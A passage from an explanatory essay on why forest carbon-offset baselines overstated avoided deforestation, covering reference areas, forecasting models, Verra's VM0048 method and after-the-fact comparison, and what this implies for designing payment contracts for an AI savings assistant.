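Swinfield and colleagues traced the excess to the reference areas in the 17 projects that had published maps of them. These areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest at the start, and both differences were statistically significant. In one Peruvian case, travel time averaged 13.8 hours in the reference area and 25.5 hours in the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area and 95% of the project. Farmers and loggers usually clear accessible land first, so a forecast based on an accessible area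 exaggerates the threat to a remote one.

The reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% in the independent comparison areas, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). It could also reflect when the areas were measured as well as where they were, because the reference areas were measured over the earlier historical period, according to the paper's methods section. Past deforestation rates in the reference areas and the projects didn't differ significantly either.

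To see how much each step contributed, the researchers started from the independent estimate and substituted the developers' choices one at a time.

| Calculation | Avoided deforestation (median, % of forest a year) |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18 |
| With the developer's figure for clearing inside the project | 0.20 |
| With the developer's reference area as well | 0.64 |
| After adjusting that area to the developer's type of map | 0.35 |
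| The developer's certified claim | 0.95 |

The gap between the first and last rows is significant, but most of the steps between them are not. The final step, from 0.35 to 0.95, makes up 78% of the gap. It is the part that the other steps don't explain, and Swinfield and colleagues attribute it to the forecasting models. Without the map adjustment, which they had to infer from other data, the models' share would be about 40%. So both the reference areas and the models probably mattered, but 17 projects are too few to establish how much each contributed.

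Even the 0.18% may be too high. In the test on forests without projects, a very similar matching method overestimated deforestation by an average of 0.30 percentage points a year. An error of that size here would be enough to make it look as if there was a benefit when there was none.

### Self-interest, bad luck and choice of method

Developers had reason to prefer a threatened reference area because, as West told the science magazine Eos, a more catastrophic baseline lets a project claim more credits. The bias in the reference areas fits this explanation but doesn't prove intent, since conservation projects tend to go to remote places, and the land around them is usually easier to reach. Verra's approved methods also gave developers wide latitude in choosing a reference area. Two of the four required the pressures on the reference area to be within 10% of the range found in the project,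 one allowed 20%, and one set no limit.

An honest forecast can still fail, as happened in Brazil. From 2004 the government acted against illegal clearing and related causes of forest loss, and deforestation fell substantially until 2012. Project baselines based on the high rates before 2004 didn't account for this decline. Because the baselines stayed fixed, developers received credits for forest that government policy had saved. Similarly, the savings assistant gets credit for extra savings that come from its client's raise.

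But national policy explains much less elsewhere. West and colleagues note that none of the six countries in their 2023 study had a comparable fall in deforestation after the projects began, yet the projects' baselines were far too high. They suggest three reasons, which their data can't separate: poor foresight, baselines that nobody updated as conditions changed, and deliberate inflation.

Developers could also try several approved methods and keep the one expected to yield the most credits. Swinfield and colleagues cite earlier work showing that developers tended to choose methods with higher estimates, and add that more credible options were usually available. For four projects, one of Verra's own methods gave results that didn't differ significantly from the independent ones. This is the same problem as the several sealed formulas described earlier, except that here developers could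 openly discard the methods they didn't use. The certifier was a weak check because it also earned more when projects issued more credits.

### Giving the baseline to someone else

Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, reports that Verra published a new method, VM0048, in November 2023. Under VM0048, Verra manages the setting of baselines, and developers no longer choose a reference area. The baseline starts from the average deforestation rate across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over five or six years. Independent data providers do the analysis, which matters because they have no direct stake in the number of credits and Verra still does.

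Swinfield and colleagues call this a substantial improvement but think it is insufficient because the baseline is still a forecast. In jurisdictions without a programme, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. If jurisdictions joined at random, those errors would tend to cancel out. But a government that expects clearing to fall soon has more reason to join, and it would then earn credits for a decline that would have happened anyway. The prospect of joining might also encourage extra clearing beforehand, which would raise the baseline just as the Rumford mill's extra electricity purchases did. The new rules also allow individual projects inside a jurisdiction to use baselines from spatial models, which were part of the original problem.

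They therefore want certifiers to issue credits only after comparing each project with matched forest over the same years. This need not delay payment, because certifiers already wait to measure clearing inside the project. Verra has adopted similar rules for tree planting and for better management of existing forests. The main obstacle seems to be commercial, because developers would not know in advance how many credits they would get, and most would get far fewer. If a typical project could sell only a quarter as many, it would have to charge about four times as much per credit to earn the same income.

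After-the-fact comparison also has weaknesses. West and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately damage the comparison forests to make a project look better, and that a long project may outlast every suitable comparison area. A project can also look better than it is by accident, if it pushes loggers into nearby comparison forests. Swinfield and colleagues excluded land within 5 km of any project for this reason, but they acknowledge that the effects can spread further.

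### What carries over to AI agents

People ran these projects to protect forests, so applying the findings to AI agents is an inference. The clearest parallel is that the excess didn't depend on anyone changing a baseline after it was fixed. The reference area, model and method were chosen earlier, and fixing the baseline kept those choices in place for years. The same could happen if an assistant's provider picked the reference households and the forecasting model. Paying the custodian a percentage of the provider's income would recreate the certifier's conflict of interest.

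The forest researchers' case for later data is a reason not to lock the baseline's numbers in advance, but the method for calculating them can still be locked. In the test by Rau and colleagues, the matching used only records up to 2011, so someone could have published the list of comparison plots that year and filled in their deforestation later. That would be a fixed formula like the one in the savings contract, with plots of forest in place of donor households. The evaluators mostly chose their methods after the results existed. Anyone paying by such a method would have to lock the code first, or Verra's complaint about cherry-picking would apply to the contract.

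The size of the improvement probably won't carry over to household finances, because a household has only a few years of bank statements. Satellites have recorded the same forests for decades, and an analyst can choose among huge numbers of similar plots.

Providers may also object to waiting for the final figure. Rau and colleagues mention that Britain's Woodland Carbon Code lets landowners either take credits based on a forecast or wait for verified ones that are worth more. A savings contract could combine the two by paying monthly against a $200 forecast and settling against the donors at the end of the year. Suppose a recession lowers the donors' baseline to $170 and the assistant keeps the client's saving at $200. The provider receives nothing during the year and $72 at settlement. If a boom instead raises the baseline to $230 and the assistant increases the saving to $260, the provider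 collects $144 during the year and has to return $72. The custodian should therefore hold back part of the monthly payments until settlement.
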